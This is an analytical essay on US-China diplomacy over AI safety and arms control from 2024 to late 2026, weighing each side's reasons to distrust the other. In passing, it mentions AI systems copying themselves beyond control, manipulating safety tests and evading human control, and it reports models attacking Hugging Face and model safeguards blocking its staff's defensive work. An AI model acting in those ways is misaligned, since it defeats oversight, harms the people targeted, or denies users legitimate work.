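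In September 2026, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about Anthropic's claim that people linked to the Chinese government had used its chatbot to gather information on Uyghurs and others. Mao said she was not familiar with the specifics but opposed attempts to "throw mud at China" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2026*). Her answer carries almost no information, because she would probably have given it whether or not the claim was true.

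Experts have less reason to bargain than governments do, but their statements can mislead in other ways. Chinese scholars can criticize Washington freely but can hardly criticize Beijing, so few of them publish doubts about whether the Party will keep its word, even if they have them. In both countries, most people who join unofficial dialogues already favored cooperation. The most useful testimony comes from people who say something awkward for their own side.

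### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round. The R Street Institute blames Beijing for limiting the discussion by sending diplomats instead of engineers. But officials from the White House and the State Department, not engineers, led the American delegation too.

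The presidents got further that November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries. The United States had adopted the policy in 2022 and had been urging China to match it, so China was the one that changed its position. The statement required little of either country, since neither is known to have planned to give that decision to a machine. It also included no means of verification, and Biden had only two months left in office.

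### Three summits in 2026

Sheehan reports that after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an official AI dialogue. Recalling the visit in September, Xi stressed an agreement to build a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. On the morning of their meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng earlier that week and proposed that the two countries notify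 each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called these talks the countries' first AI dialogue, omitting their earlier talks in Geneva.

Trump's public rejection of rules is compatible with his officials' private diplomacy, although Roytburg sees a gap between them. A government can report accidents without limiting what its companies build. Trump's claim about China's position is harder to defend. Xi has not endorsed a cap on training, but he has repeatedly asked for more coordination than Trump wanted.

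The written accounts of the September summit agreed on the main points, an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed these seventh and added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House as saying that the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list used "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but the difference suggests that American officials sometimes announce agreements that the Chinese side will not put in writing.

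That happened again over something more important. On November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He first described a rule covering "any military decisions" by AI. He then said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that chose and attacked a single truck would break the first rule but probably not the second.

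Neither government included the agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI in a written statement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention the armed forces, or whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

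Beijing tends to present itself as the responsible power on AI, so it had a good reason to publicize such a deal. Its silence is some evidence that the leaders spoke only in general terms, or that Chinese officials did not want a written commitment to bind the army. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. But unlike the Lima statement, the conversation gave neither country a sentence to quote if the other deployed autonomous weapons next year.

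Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What Americans expect of Beijing

Dodge and Hochberg are the most distrustful of the American experts discussed here. They think China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because it is behind, so it would gain from any agreement that slowed everyone else while it kept going. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while Party members would make sure that nobody in China did. They put the chance that a treaty would limit autocracies at "essentially zero". At that probability, no agreement is worth signing, however large the benefits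 of mutual restraint.

They would instead have the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and skilled people, and develop AI as fast as possible. They argue that AI limits would be unenforceable because the existing chip controls leak, citing a smuggling case in Singapore and Chinese organizations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. But the same leaks would also undermine the controls they recommend.

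According to a footnote in their article, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the middle section, using ideas from one author's conversation with it. That section includes the claim that verification is almost impossible against an adversary. The claim may be right, but it should not count as a separate expert's judgment.

The R Street Institute accepts talks but opposes signing any agreement. Besides the Soviet germ program, its main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and R Street argues that the other members had by then organized their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. Two facts weaken this example. For much of that time, Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaty allowed, so American budgets also held back the navy. Japan had to give two years' notice, which the other members could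 use to start building.

R Street prefers something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which restricted neither side. It also criticizes its own government, objecting that the Treasury Department, which leads the American delegation, should not set technical standards for AI safety.

Sheehan also avoids binding limits but expects more from the talks. Under the proposal, "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its own AI safer because that served its own interests, whatever the other did. The two would share ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. Some of this knowledge could also help build more capable models, so Sheehan would have them share only what mainly improves safety, such as a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

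Sheehan thinks American officials can learn from a long technical conversation whether the Chinese side has studied a risk seriously, even though they should not believe what Chinese officials tell them. Serious study is harder to fake than concern. This seems right for engineers who work on the tests, but a government could send its best engineers to the talks and ignore them at home.

He also warns against trading chips for safety promises, because a government that improves safety only as a concession will do it badly. This argument is strong for safety testing, where half-hearted work is useless, but weaker for a cap on training, because a lab that stays under the cap has complied even if it resents it. His plan would do little about a race in which both governments understand the danger but neither will slow down first, and he concedes that the plan might not be enough.

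Wagman thinks the two countries could agree on binding brakes on AI development without trusting each other. They disagree about censorship, surveillance and military AI, but neither gains from an AI system that copies itself beyond anyone's control or helps someone make a biological weapon. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing use. If these signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop until safeguards caught up.

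Each government would give up less under Wagman's plan than under a permanent cap, because companies could work normally until a warning sign appeared. But the signs would usually appear first in the country that was ahead. Its government would have to stop its best lab just when that lab was close to a breakthrough, and would be tempted to deny that the sign had appeared. Its rival would need access to the lab to check, since nobody can measure from outside how much research AI is doing. The plan relies on inspections instead of trust, but each government would still have to persuade its companies and armed forces to admit the inspectors.

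In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib take the opposite view from Dodge and Hochberg of what Beijing wants. They expect China to refuse any pacing deal that would leave it permanently in second place. They therefore propose that the United States threaten "throttling", meaning tighter limits on trade and chips, to push China toward a mutual deal.

In the earlier example, China's payoff was 10 from mutual restraint, −30 from being cheated and 0 from racing, so it would accept a deal only if it thought the United States was at least 75% likely to comply. If throttling lowered China's payoff from racing to −10, that threshold would fall to 50%.

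| What China expects of US limits on trade and chips | Confidence in US compliance that China needs |
|---|---|
| No throttling, deal or no deal | 75% |
| Throttling if it refuses, none if it agrees | 50% |
| An even chance of throttling if it refuses, none if it agrees | 62.5% |
| Throttling, deal or no deal | 75% |

The last row is the biggest problem for Goldstein and Salib, because the threat they propose works only if China also believes the United States would lift the limits after a deal. Many members of Congress want strict chip controls for reasons unrelated to pacing.

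China also has reason to doubt that Washington would carry out its threat. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as torn between making deals with China and enforcing the controls, and expects a compromise. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the Trump administration's own deals contradict its promise of strict controls. *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (The Steady State and Jenkins, 2026) makes a similar complaint about chip sales. Bonnie Jenkins ran arms control policy at the State Department under Biden, so she has a partisan reason to criticize Trump, but a Chinese official could still cite all three papers.

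### What Chinese officials and scholars expect of Washington

In their best-known comment on pacing, Chinese officials dismissed the idea. In September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents this remark alongside Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would endanger American security.

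Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so a Chinese reader could reasonably take the essay as a request that China slow down while it was behind. An editorial in the state-run *Global Times* attacked the essay as a disguised attempt to hold China back. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that President Trump was meanwhile telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

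They also report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. He was writing for a Chinese audience and had less to gain from foreigners than a foreign ministry spokesperson does, so his concern is probably sincere. But according to the *Guardian*, he also warned of a threat to Communist Party rule, which a government could protect itself from by controlling what chatbots tell the public.

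In an interview with Anton Leicht the day after Guo spoke, Scott Singer attributes the ministry's response partly to fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. He does not think this position is permanent and expects it might change if Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models. Chinese scientists offer some support for this. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and other senior Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing. They signed a statement that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. Their list is close to Wagman's. But the signatories had chosen to attend an AI safety meeting and could not commit the Party to anything.

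Chinese officials express a fear of containment in nearly everything they say about AI. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". When an American agency accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of stealing the capabilities of American models, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning denied it and asked Washington to "earnestly act on" what the two presidents had agreed (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*).

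China has tried to build support for this view abroad. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, one of the 29, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology. The council also heard from Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked that summer. His staff tried to use closed American models to defend against the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. The incident gave Beijing a strong argument that American control of AI does not make everyone safer.

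Chinese arms control experts also have an older objection to inspections. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), a collection edited by Li Bin and Tong Zhao, explains that many of them think transparency burdens the weaker side more, because a small arsenal survives partly by staying hidden. China has therefore preferred statements of intent, such as its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which American officials tend to discount because nobody can verify it. An inspector who counted China's AI chips would likewise show Washington how far behind China was and where to find the chips in a war.

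Other Chinese writers doubt that American promises last. The foreign ministry's *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023) lists the Paris Agreement, the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty among the commitments the United States has abandoned. The document is propaganda, but the United States did withdraw from all three. Yan Xuetong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues in *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019) that a country needs a reputation for keeping its promises in order to lead others, and that Trump's withdrawals damaged America's reputation.

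On this view, a Chinese negotiator could expect a deal with Trump to last, at best, until January 2029, just over two years away. That might be long enough to justify sharing accident reports, but not dismantling chip clusters.

Chinese officials also doubt that the US government will act consistently even under one president. Two weeks after American and Chinese negotiators held trade talks in Madrid in mid-September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China's commerce ministry complained that the US had introduced a string of new measures since the talks, and China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. The presidents suspended both sets of rules after meeting in South Korea that October. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.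 The department may have been following Trump's wishes both times, but Chinese officials would find it hard to tell.

### Faults each side sees only in the other

Most of these complaints rest on facts about the rival's domestic politics, and most of the critics could have found something similar at home.

| Complaint | Fact behind it | Equivalent on the critic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Americans: Beijing can ignore a treaty it has signed | Chinese courts answer to the Party | Trump declined to enforce the TikTok law for about a year after the Supreme Court upheld it |
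| Americans: an adversary will cheat in secret | The Soviet germ program | The secret American germ projects of the late 1990s |
| Americans: Beijing wants limits only to catch up | China has fewer advanced chips | Amodei's version of pacing would preserve the American lead |
| Chinese: the next president may leave | Elections and past treaty exits | A Chinese spokesman dismissed the Hong Kong treaty as a historical document |
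| Chinese: Washington uses safety to deny technology | Chip controls | China's own draft controls on exports of AI technology |
| Chinese: American agencies undercut the presidents' agreements | New chip rules around the time of talks | Chinese factories made banned CFC-11 for years |

Some of these equivalents differ in scale or purpose. The American germ projects were tiny compared with the Soviet program. China's draft controls cover its own technology, as American controls mostly do, but the United States is also trying to stop China from making advanced chips, and China is not trying to do the same to the United States. On the other hand, the United States has openly left more arms control agreements than China has, partly because China has joined fewer that limit its own weapons.

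Dodge and Hochberg go furthest in overlooking their own side's unreliability. They write that American institutions ruled out any cheating while arms control agreements were in force. This ignores the dispute over whether the CIA's model germ bomb violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and the ability of presidents to leave a treaty legally when it becomes inconvenient. If Beijing had already destroyed its chips, a lawful American exit would hurt it nearly as much as American cheating.

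Chinese officials similarly overlook the uncertainty about their own country's future leadership. They ask who will be US president in 2029, but an American could just as well ask who will lead China in 2036, when Xi will be 83. Nobody outside the Party's leadership would have a say in choosing his successor, and American diplomats would have no campaign speeches from which to learn the contenders' views on AI, as Chinese diplomats do before a US election.
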